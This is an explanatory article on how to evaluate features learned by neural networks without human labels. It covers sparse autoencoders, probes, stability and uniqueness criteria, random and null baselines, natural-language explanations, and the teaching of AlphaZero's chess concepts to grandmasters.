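# How to evaluate the quality of learned features in neural networks without human-defined categories

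## What a learned feature is and what the tests ask of it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for each position in the input, called the activation at that position. In a language model, a position is a token (a word or a piece of one), and the list usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody chooses what the numbers mean, and the information in them is a by-product of training the network to produce good outputs.

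Interpretability research tries to work out what information a network's activations carry. One common method is to extract features, which are candidate units in the activations, each with a rule for when it is active on an input. Calling a unit a feature does not imply that the network uses it or that a person would have a name for it. Some writers use a stricter definition. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature predict some concept and also have a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Under the weaker definition, whether a candidate meets either condition is an open question, and it is hard to answer because a trained network comes with no list of correct features to check against.

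### Activations, directions and superposition

An activation of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, measures how far an activation extends along a direction. The activation (3, 4) extends 5 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8), since 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and 0 units along (0.8, −0.6). A single neuron is the special case in which the direction follows one axis. For example, the dot product with (1, 0) is the activation's first number.

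Researchers first tried to interpret neurons one at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work with a small example. Suppose a layer holds a single number, and two features each switch on independently with probability *p*. One feature adds 1 to the number and the other subtracts 1, so a reader can take a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. This fails only when both features are on and cancel to zero, which happens with probability *p*². At *p* = 0.05, that is one input in 400, and the expected total squared error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for a layer that represents only one feature and always reports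 the other as absent. Sharing the number therefore reduces error when features are rare. However, a reader restricted to a linear formula can never recover more than half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare they are.

Whether large language models work this way is less certain. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and point out that neurons can respond to several things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two features are stored at right angles. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the features' directions still don't overlap.

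Treating features as directions is an assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the strong claim that networks represent all their features as directions from the weak claim that they represent some of them that way. The strong claim has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange around a circle.

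### Two ways of getting a feature: the sparse autoencoder and the probe

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The full set is its dictionary. The SAE has two parts. For an activation *h*, the encoder computes one coefficient per direction:

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here uᵢ is a learned weight vector, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Feature *i* is active when zᵢ is above zero. The decoder then adds up the directions dᵢ, each scaled by its coefficient, plus a constant *c*:

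ĥ = c + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Training lowers the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients zᵢ to zero. The researcher sets the penalty's weight λ.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions spaced evenly around the plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder weights equal the directions, every offset is zero and λ = 0.2. The activation (2, 0) gives dot products of 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which matches the activation exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. Lowering the first offset to −0.1 reduces the coefficient to 1.9, which raises the squared error to 0.01 but cuts the penalty to 0.38, for a total of 0.39. The loss is lower even though the coefficient is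 now too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Overlap between directions also causes errors. If the first two directions are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder gives each a coefficient of only 0.5. If all three are present equally, they sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when none are present.

Real dictionaries are far bigger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active across a sample of ten million tokens. The researcher picks the size of the dictionary, so having 34 million directions is not evidence that the network holds 34 million features. Later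 designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. For instance, the Top-k SAE keeps only the *k* largest coefficients and drops the sparsity penalty.

A probe starts with a property that someone has already chosen. The researcher collects activations, labels each one (French text or not, say), and fits a small predictor. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes a score w · h + b from the activation h and converts it to a probability. With weight vector w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation (2, 1) scores 1.5, which becomes a probability of 0.82 that the text is French. The activation (0, 1) scores −1.5, which becomes 0.18. Scaling w to length one gives the probe's direction, about (0.83, −0.55), which is a candidate feature like any other.

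### The usual scores

Four kinds of score are most common in the literature. Reconstruction error is the distance between the activation *h* and the SAE's reconstruction ĥ. Papers often restate it as explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. A related score, loss recovered, measures how using the reconstruction affects the network's predictions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for SAEs, runs the network three times: as normal, with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in place of the activation. If the prediction losses are 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, the score is (3.5 − 8.0) / (3.0 − 8.0) = 0.9.

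Papers almost always report reconstruction quality alongside L0, the average number of active features per input. The two trade off because allowing more active features makes reconstruction easier.

Automated explanation replaces a human reader with a language model. The pipeline runs a large body of text through the network and the SAE and collects passages on which a given feature is active. A language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in passages that the explainer did not see. The score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to write the descriptions and make the predictions, and found 100 random SAE features clearly more predictable than 100 random neurons.

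The remaining kind of test, probing for labelled concepts, checks whether one or a few features are enough to predict the known labels in a dataset.

None of this settles whether a feature is good. Reconstruction error and L0 measure compression, and a dictionary can compress well with the wrong features. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs of matching size on them. Two SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions. A Top-k SAE recovered nearly all of them in the same setting, so SAEs don't always fail this way, but the true directions in a real network are unknown, so we can't check how many an SAE has recovered. Automated explanation and labelled probing need a description in human language or a set of labels, so a feature that matters to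 the network but matches no human category can score badly on both. SAEs with frozen random directions also come close to fully trained ones on some of these scores.

### Four criteria, and the question of use

Karvonen and colleagues say the field depends on proxies because it lacks ground-truth labels. Another approach is to test for properties that a good feature should have regardless of what it represents. The four properties are stability, uniqueness, sensitivity and accessibility. A related question is whether the network uses the feature.

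**Stability** is how reliably a feature reappears when someone repeats the extraction with another random seed, data sample or setting. Suppose a researcher trains five SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. A direction that is active on French text appears nearly unchanged in all five, so it passes the test. Another direction, active on one odd phrase from a few forum posts, fails because it appears in only one SAE and has no close match in the others. Barez and colleagues note that frequent, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a good deal.

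A feature passes the **uniqueness** test if no other decomposition fits the activations as well as the one it belongs to. Suppose all activations in a plane lie on two rays, some of the form (t, 0) and the rest of the form (0, t), with t positive. The only pair of directions that can rebuild every point with a single active feature is (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both pass. If the activations instead form a perfectly round cloud, rotating the whole dictionary, encoder included, by any angle leaves the loss unchanged, so every direction in it fails.

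**Sensitivity** is the share of relevantly similar inputs on which the feature is active, whereas specificity is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and checked it on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In every language, it had the highest average activation of any feature. The feature passed this test, but on only a handful of sentences, and they say that sensitivity is hard to measure at scale, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. Karvonen and colleagues describe a failure in which a feature for words that start with S is active on 95% of such words and silent on an arbitrary 5%. It may miss "short", for example, because a separate feature for "short" has taken over that information. The feature's sensitivity is 0.95, but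 the words it misses follow no rule that a user could guess.

**Accessibility** is how little computation or data a reader needs to recover the information a feature carries, so it always depends on the kind of reader. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at telling black stones from white, but 99% at the fourth of seven layers when telling the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a stone's colour from its ownership, so the network does carry the colour information, but in a form that linear probes recover poorly.

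**Use** means that changing the feature changes the network's later computation or output. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature passes this test, but the response to such an extreme value is better evidence that the network can respond to the feature than of how much it relies on the feature in ordinary text.

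The example of a feature that fails the criterion of use also shows that the criteria are logically separate. In a study by Braun and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, a standard SAE devoted 593 of its features to a cluster around one high-variance direction. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along that direction with its value from other inputs, at every token after the first, the network's output barely changed. Standard SAEs were nonetheless stable across seeds in the same study. This is to be expected, because covering a high-variance direction lowers the reconstruction error, so each new run should find it again whether or not later layers use it. The finding covers one direction at one layer, but one case is enough to show that stability across seeds doesn't imply that the network uses a feature.

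Results on other pairs of tests can also differ. A training run with a fixed starting point and data order returns the same dictionary every time, even on the round cloud, so a stable dictionary need not be unique. A feature that is active on every input has perfect sensitivity but gives a reader no information. Shi and colleagues note that linear probes can read many properties from untrained networks with random weights, so a property can be accessible without the network having learned to use it. Features that the network uses may not be stable either, since the features differed from seed to seed when Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve the network's output.

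## Finding where human categories enter the test

Before testing a feature, an evaluator chooses which inputs to run, which layer to read, who decides that two inputs are alike, and what counts as a good score. Each choice can bring in a human category. A feature may then pass because it matches something the evaluator already had a word for, or fail because it doesn't, and neither result is good evidence about the network. The first step is to list these choices, look for signs that each one favours familiar features and, where possible, replace it with something that doesn't depend on a human category.

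Ordinary training does not force a network to divide the world as people do. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, list this among the basic difficulties that every interpretability method faces. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) treats the belief that networks happen to learn human concepts as a misconception. Networks can solve simple classification tasks with shortcuts. An artificial image that strongly activates a neuron can also contain wing-like shapes even if the neuron does not represent wings.

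### Labels, data and layers

Human categories enter most obviously through labels, since a probe can only find properties that someone thought to label. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that much of interpretability research has the same limitation and that its findings are therefore a biased sample. Network Dissection, for example, compares units in an image network with a fixed vocabulary of visual concepts, and the persona-vector method starts from a written description of a personality trait. They compare this to Fermi's puzzle about extraterrestrial life. The range of possible representations is vast, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones, perhaps because they look for little else.

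An evaluator can estimate how much the labels leave out by deleting every direction found with them and measuring how well the network still performs. A small drop in performance suggests that the network relies mostly on other information, though it may also hold copies of the labelled information elsewhere. The evaluator can also replace labels with contrasts taken from the network's own behaviour, such as the difference between an option it chose and one it rejected.

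The data sample matters because a feature that is never active in the sample can't be found. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, measured this effect in a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. They ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to rebuild them. All their rank estimates used 17,184 positions. At layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. An evaluator using only human games would have missed some directions that AlphaZero's play uses. More varied positions could also raise the rank, but the raw board inputs had almost the same rank in both samples (730 and 728). Rank is still a crude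 measure, because a direction with hardly any variation counts as much as one with a lot. The remedy is to sample from both the network's own output and human material, and to repeat the extraction on each.

The choice of layer can hide a difference. In the same measurements, both samples had a rank of 64 at layer 20, the most that layer allows, so comparing their ranks there could not have revealed a difference. Researchers often go straight to late layers because they believe these hold more complex concepts. Schut and colleagues did so too, but they then used rank to choose layers 19 and 23 from among the late ones. An evaluator can run a label-free measure such as rank at every layer and report all the results. Picking the layer that yields the most nameable features would bias all later results toward features people can name.

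### Explanations, judges and scores

A written explanation can bring in human categories even when nobody supplied labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from those words alone. These systems explained 60 to 80% of the variance in activations, but the training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The text reads like an explanation partly because the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude had written.

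*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post, describes a test of whether the descriptions need to be true. The experimenters trained one system in the usual way on activations from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained another using false descriptions written by Claude in the first stage. The usual system explained 70% of the variance and the second explained 68%, although a Claude model judged 99.3% of the second system's claims implausible. Even in the usual system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training for reconstruction. A few true details may account for most of this performance. Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system trained only on the paragraph about that word still explained 67%.

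These were small systems. The one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for Claude Opus 4.6 did better on plausibility, with 64% of its claims about general themes holding up but only 24% of those about details. Its reconstruction was worse, at 61%, so in that comparison too, a higher reconstruction score didn't mean truer explanations. An evaluator who relies on written explanations should therefore train a control on false descriptions and check important claims by intervention. In one such check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the explanation of a half-finished rhyming couplet. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the network. The couplet's ending changed as intended about half the time.

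Even accurate verbal descriptions may cover only part of a network. Anthropic has studied a set of representations, which it calls J-space, that Claude can put into words. When the researchers blocked J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. A test that requires a verbal description could therefore miss much of what supports grammar and fluent speech.

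A person or language model judging which inputs are similar also introduces human categories, so the evaluator should record who or what made the judgments and on what basis.

The score itself can favour features that are easy to name, as automated explanation does. An evaluator can check for this by removing low-scoring and high-scoring features in turn and comparing the damage to the network's output. High-scoring features can also be unimportant. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on networks trained on formal languages, in which some SAE features tracked interpretable properties of the input but had little causal effect on the computation. It is safer to rank features by stability and effect before anyone reads a description, and to report the explanation score separately.

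### Assumptions about the network

Extraction methods also rely on assumptions about how the network stores information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these assumptions cannot all be removed, because no method can separate the factors behind a set of data without assuming something about their structure. An evaluator can, however, state the assumptions, vary them, and see which results still hold.

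A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that each feature is a single direction. Some language models break this assumption by representing the days of the week as points on a circle, where no single direction gives a day's position. If a nonlinear readout predicts much better than a linear one on new data, the feature may not be a single direction, and the evaluator can then test a group of directions as one candidate. Schut and colleagues also searched only for sparse, linear concept vectors, and they acknowledge that they may have missed other concepts.

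An SAE also assumes that only a few features matter at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that Top-k designs also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Suppose three features have coefficients of 5, 4 and 0.3, and the SAE keeps the two largest. If later layers multiply them by 1, 1 and 20, their contributions to the output are 5, 4 and 6, so the SAE has discarded the feature that matters most. To check for this, the evaluator can restore the discarded coefficients one at a time and measure the change in the network's output. If some have large effects, the evaluator should select features by effect instead of coefficient size. It also helps to vary *k* or the sparsity penalty and keep only conclusions that hold across settings.

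The deepest assumption is that the network has separate units at all. An SAE produces a list of units because that is the only kind of answer it can give, and it would do so even for a perfectly round cloud of activations. One check uses a path between two activations, z_A and z_B, which Pierucci and colleagues write as

z(α) = (1 − α) z_A + α z_B, with α running from 0 to 1.

The evaluator puts points from this path into the network and records the output. A gradual change suggests a continuum that the SAE has cut into pieces. A sudden switch fits a discrete category better, but later layers can also produce a switch from a smooth quantity. The evaluator should therefore look at the next few layers as well as the final output. If the units look artificial, the evaluator can still describe the shape of the activations. Pierucci and colleagues suggest measuring how many dimensions a structure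 fills, which states are neighbours, and which transformations leave it unchanged. These measurements don't require counting or naming features.

### Identifying a feature without interpreting it

If names no longer decide the result, the evaluator needs another way to specify what is being tested. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce its pattern of activity, and intervene on it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can use human concepts to describe the distinction it encodes. Coordinates or a laboratory procedure are enough to identify something, much as astronomers can catalogue and track an object before they know what it is.

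The difference becomes clear beside a definition that includes meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding, set three conditions for saying that activations represent a property Z. The activations must carry information about Z, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network mistake an input without Z for one that has it. An evaluator can't start on any of these without first choosing Z. Identification needs only a measurable outcome, Y, and a difference of this form:

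P(Y | do(z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(z))

Here *z* is the feature's value, δ is a change to it, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. Y needn't be a familiar behaviour. In one invented example, Y is the chance that the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter *a*. Pierucci and colleagues recommend choosing the feature and the outcome on one set of data and testing them on another, because a search over many features and outcomes will find some striking pairs by chance.

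They then give three signs of a feature with no human name:

- Researchers can find it reliably across a defined set of contexts.
- Intervening on it changes the network's computation or behaviour.
- Descriptions of it are weak or keep changing, while its activity and effects stay the same.

The evidence from descriptions is the hardest to interpret, because a poor explanation method or a direction that blends two ordinary features would produce the same pattern. If a direction is active on both legal text and recipes, one explainer may call it "formal language" and another "lists of items", even though legal text and recipes are each easy to name. Before calling a feature unnameable, an evaluator should try to split it and should try several explanation methods.

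A feature may also have a name that almost fits. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes it, and one could measure how much of the feature's activity that phrase fails to predict. All of their candidate features are hypothetical. Researchers can use the three signs to search for such features, but the paper doesn't report that anyone has found one.

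### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also use cardinality, the size of a set, to give a reason to expect a gap between what a network can distinguish and what people can describe. They define a property of activation space as any set of activations, and an activation has the property if it is in the set. A description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions can be listed in a numbered order, from shortest to longest. But if there are infinitely many activations, the properties can't be listed this way.

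Cantor's diagonal method shows why a list of descriptions can't cover every property. Once the meaning of every description is fixed, we can pair each one with a different activation, s₁ with the first, s₂ with the second, and so on. We then define a new property that includes s₁ exactly when the first described property excludes it, includes s₂ exactly when the second excludes it, and so on. The new property differs from every described property on at least one activation, so no description on the list picks it out.

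The proof is sound, but the property it produces is an arbitrary set of points, chosen only to differ from everything on the list. There is no reason to think training would lead a network to compute it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this limit, saying that most sets of activations represent nothing and that whether trained networks use undescribable sets is an empirical question.

Real networks weaken the argument further because they store numbers with finite precision. A layer of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible states and therefore 2^65,536 properties. One could describe any of these properties by listing the states that have it, so none is strictly undescribable, but most have no short description. There are at most 2^8,000 texts of 1,000 8-bit characters, which is a tiny fraction of 2^65,536.

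However, the count of all properties is the wrong one for judging learned features. A linear feature on this layer needs two weights and an offset, so at 16 bits each, six bytes specify exactly when the feature is active. Anything a network computes has a finite, exact description in its weights and the code that runs them. For a large network, that description is usually useless to a person. Counting properties can't show whether people could come to understand what such a feature tracks.

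### The case for human concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take up that question. They use "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a network's computation but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. A concept that people lack today but could learn with good explanations isn't alien. They also propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and its weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour.

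An analogy with computers motivates the principle. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps a person with enough time, notes and tools can likewise follow any explanation. But following each step of a calculation may not amount to understanding it. Someone could work through a network's arithmetic by hand and still have no idea why it gave its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the complexity class undefined and don't argue that the principle is true. They claim that interpretability research depends on something like it, because the project would stall if most important concepts were alien. That is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it isn't evidence for it.

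McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, even though the network had never seen a human game. They also broke the activations into parts without using labels and found several that people could interpret. So the overlap with human concepts isn't just an effect of training on human material. But these methods can't show how much of what the network learned lies outside that overlap, because the predictions covered only known concepts and a person had to recognise the unlabelled parts.

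A different objection is that a feature isn't interpretable if nobody can relate it to their own concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) develop this view in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. They treat interpretability as a network's ability to communicate with a particular person, and a word such as "intraepithelial" may help a doctor but not a patient. They imagine giving the person a knob for each human concept and a display of the network's units. In the simplest case, the units are aligned with the person's concepts if each unit responds to only one knob and its average value moves steadily up or steadily down as that knob turns.

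A unit can respond to only one knob and still be unreadable. Suppose it encodes object sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the values 3, 1, 4 and 2. The unit depends only on size and preserves all the information about it, but a person who makes the object bigger can't guess whether the unit's value will rise or fall.

Alignment is the right standard for explaining a decision to someone. It doesn't measure how well a feature describes the network, a question Marconato and colleagues explicitly set aside. An evaluator can therefore report alignment as a result about a feature and a named group of readers. A low score wouldn't be evidence that the feature describes the network badly, and the score might rise if the readers learned more.

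### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested whether readers can learn unfamiliar concepts. They first looked for chess positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, so each position came with a line of play it chose and lines it rejected. For each candidate concept, the researchers searched without human labels for a vector *v* with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that the dot product v · z was higher at each step of the chosen line than at the matching step of the rejected ones. They reversed this condition for plans that avoid something.

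The candidates then had to pass two filters. For the first, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained this student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the second, a novelty filter, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and separately from those in human games. They kept a concept only if the error was smaller with AlphaZero's directions, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving under 2% of the original set.

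Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters never saw a name for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
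|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters' performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Treating each concept as one observation gives a standard error of about 0.3 or more from the same counts, so the gain is less certain than they report. The grandmasters also had no control condition like the one for the student networks. Studying any set of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have made them readier to look for such moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players of this standard already search for unusual ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

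In a puzzle for one concept, the grandmaster chose a natural developing move, while AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the opposing king that made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues could relate the concept to known ideas such as gaining space and recapturing material, but they couldn't say exactly what its examples had in common. A person therefore appears to have learned something usable from a concept that the researchers had identified but not fully interpreted.

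The study is thus evidence that some unfamiliar concepts are learnable. It can't show how many are unlearnable, because the researchers discarded every candidate they couldn't teach to another network. Some of those were probably known concepts or quirks of a single position, but an alien concept could have been among them.

Chess puzzles suit experts who already learn from examples, but other fields may need other methods. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose extended conversations in which a language model tracks what a person understands and adapts its teaching. They build on work that adds new words to a model's vocabulary, such as a term for what the model treats as a "good" answer, so that people can discuss concepts that have no name. They report no measured results, and they note that such teaching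 is hard to evaluate because the learner's replies are part of the method. The method also relies on a cooperative model, so they consider direct inspection of a network's internals better suited to safety-critical work.

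## Setting random baselines and measuring the noise in the scores

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the score the same test gives to something that holds no learned feature. Suppose a direction from one SAE has a cosine of 0.5 with a direction from another SAE trained with a different seed, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. That match could be strong evidence or pure chance, depending on how many directions the SAEs have and how many dimensions the activations fill. The evaluator also needs to know how much the score varies across repeated tests of the same SAE, because a gap smaller than that variation can't distinguish a feature from its baseline.

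An SAE can score well without learned features for several reasons, so three baselines are useful. Random directions show how well one direction matches others by chance. An SAE with some parts frozen at random values shows how much of a score remains when those parts learn nothing. An SAE trained on a network with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the text and the architecture rather than from what a network learns.

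### The best match that chance produces

Take one fixed direction in *n* dimensions and compare it with a random one. The cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In 768 dimensions that is 0.036, so a single random direction rarely gets above 0.1. But a dictionary of *m* directions gives chance *m* attempts. If F(t) is the probability that one random direction has a cosine below *t*, then

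P(best match below t) = F(t)^m

The median best match is the value of *t* at which this probability is one half. For 16,384 directions, F(t) has to be 0.99996, which puts *t* about 3.9 standard deviations above zero. With a standard deviation of 0.036, the median is about 0.14. Doubling the number of directions raises the median only to about 0.15.

The number of dimensions matters much more. If the activations vary in only 50 of the 768 dimensions, nearly all the directions of an SAE trained on them will lie in those 50, because the others don't help it reconstruct the activations. The standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions is then 0.14, and the median best match is about 0.52. So the match of 0.5 in the opening example, which would be striking in 768 dimensions, is about what chance would produce in 50.

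Real activations seldom have such a sharp cut-off, which is why the null (the distribution of scores that chance produces) should follow their covariance, the pattern of how much they vary in each direction. Suppose 50 directions have variance 10 and the other 718 have variance 0.1. Random vectors with this covariance have an average squared cosine of roughly

Σ λᵢ² / (Σ λᵢ)² = 5,007 / 571.8² ≈ 1/65

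where the λᵢ are the variances. They match one another about as well as random vectors in 65 dimensions, and the best chance match is about 0.46. A null with directions spread evenly over all 768 dimensions would give 0.14 and make that match look like a discovery.

To simulate the null distribution, the evaluator can estimate the covariance of the activations from a large sample. Each random dictionary then consists of vectors drawn from a normal distribution with that covariance and scaled to length one, with as many vectors as the real dictionary has directions. The best matches between these random dictionaries form the null distribution.

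### Agreement between training runs, compared with chance

Researchers often measure the agreement between two dictionaries by finding, for each direction in one, its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the other, then averaging the results. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated the expected average for random dictionaries. The prediction came within 0.03% of simulated values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

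Liu then trained SAEs on a small network with 128-dimensional activations. Reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but at that point dictionaries from different seeds agreed no better than random ones. Stopping there would have given low error but no reproducible directions. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and settled at 0.73, which is 2.44 times chance. On a larger language model, Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

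Multiples of chance are hard to compare across networks. In the small network, chance was about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would have scored only 3.3 times chance. A clearer measure is (score − null) / (1 − null), where null is the chance score. It is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match, and the small network scores 0.61.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same pattern. When SAEs were trained on stored activations with limited computing time, the similarity between their directions stayed within 1.5% of the null, even though reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training brought the directions closer, but agreement on when features were active and what they did in the network lagged. Matching directions alone therefore don't show that two runs found the same feature.

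The study also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so one odd run shifts four of the ten numbers. Treating the pairs as ten independent measurements understates the error.

Agreement far above a random baseline can still be misleading. When Liu reset inactive features during training, agreement between seeds jumped to 0.888 at the tenth pass, far above chance, but later fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. Only measuring agreement at several points in training would have shown that the gain was temporary.

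### SAEs with frozen random parts

Random directions have no encoder, so most of the usual tests don't work on them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a baseline that works with those tests. They began with artificial data, where they could check the features directly.

Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. The researchers gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. A true direction counted as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The best chance match is only about 0.34, so luck can't explain a recovery. They compared Top-k with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka, which trains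 nested dictionaries of increasing size. When all the directions were equally common, only Top-k succeeded.

The second version was more realistic, because features in real networks differ greatly in how often they occur. The rarest direction was active on about 3 inputs in a million and the most common on about 6 in 100. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The SAEs could score this well on reconstruction while missing most of the directions because the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity.

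Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, and trained SAEs with 73,728 directions. For each design they also trained three baselines on the same data:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
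- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

The comparison used explained variance, automated explanation scores, probing with the single most informative feature, and causal editing. In causal editing, the researchers moved feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model predict that Paris is in Japan without changing its other predictions about Paris.

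These are the average results over three runs for BatchTopK with about 160 active features:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the headline comparison, the best baseline for each test scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The best baseline was the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three settings and two SAE designs, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each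 SAE had three runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal.

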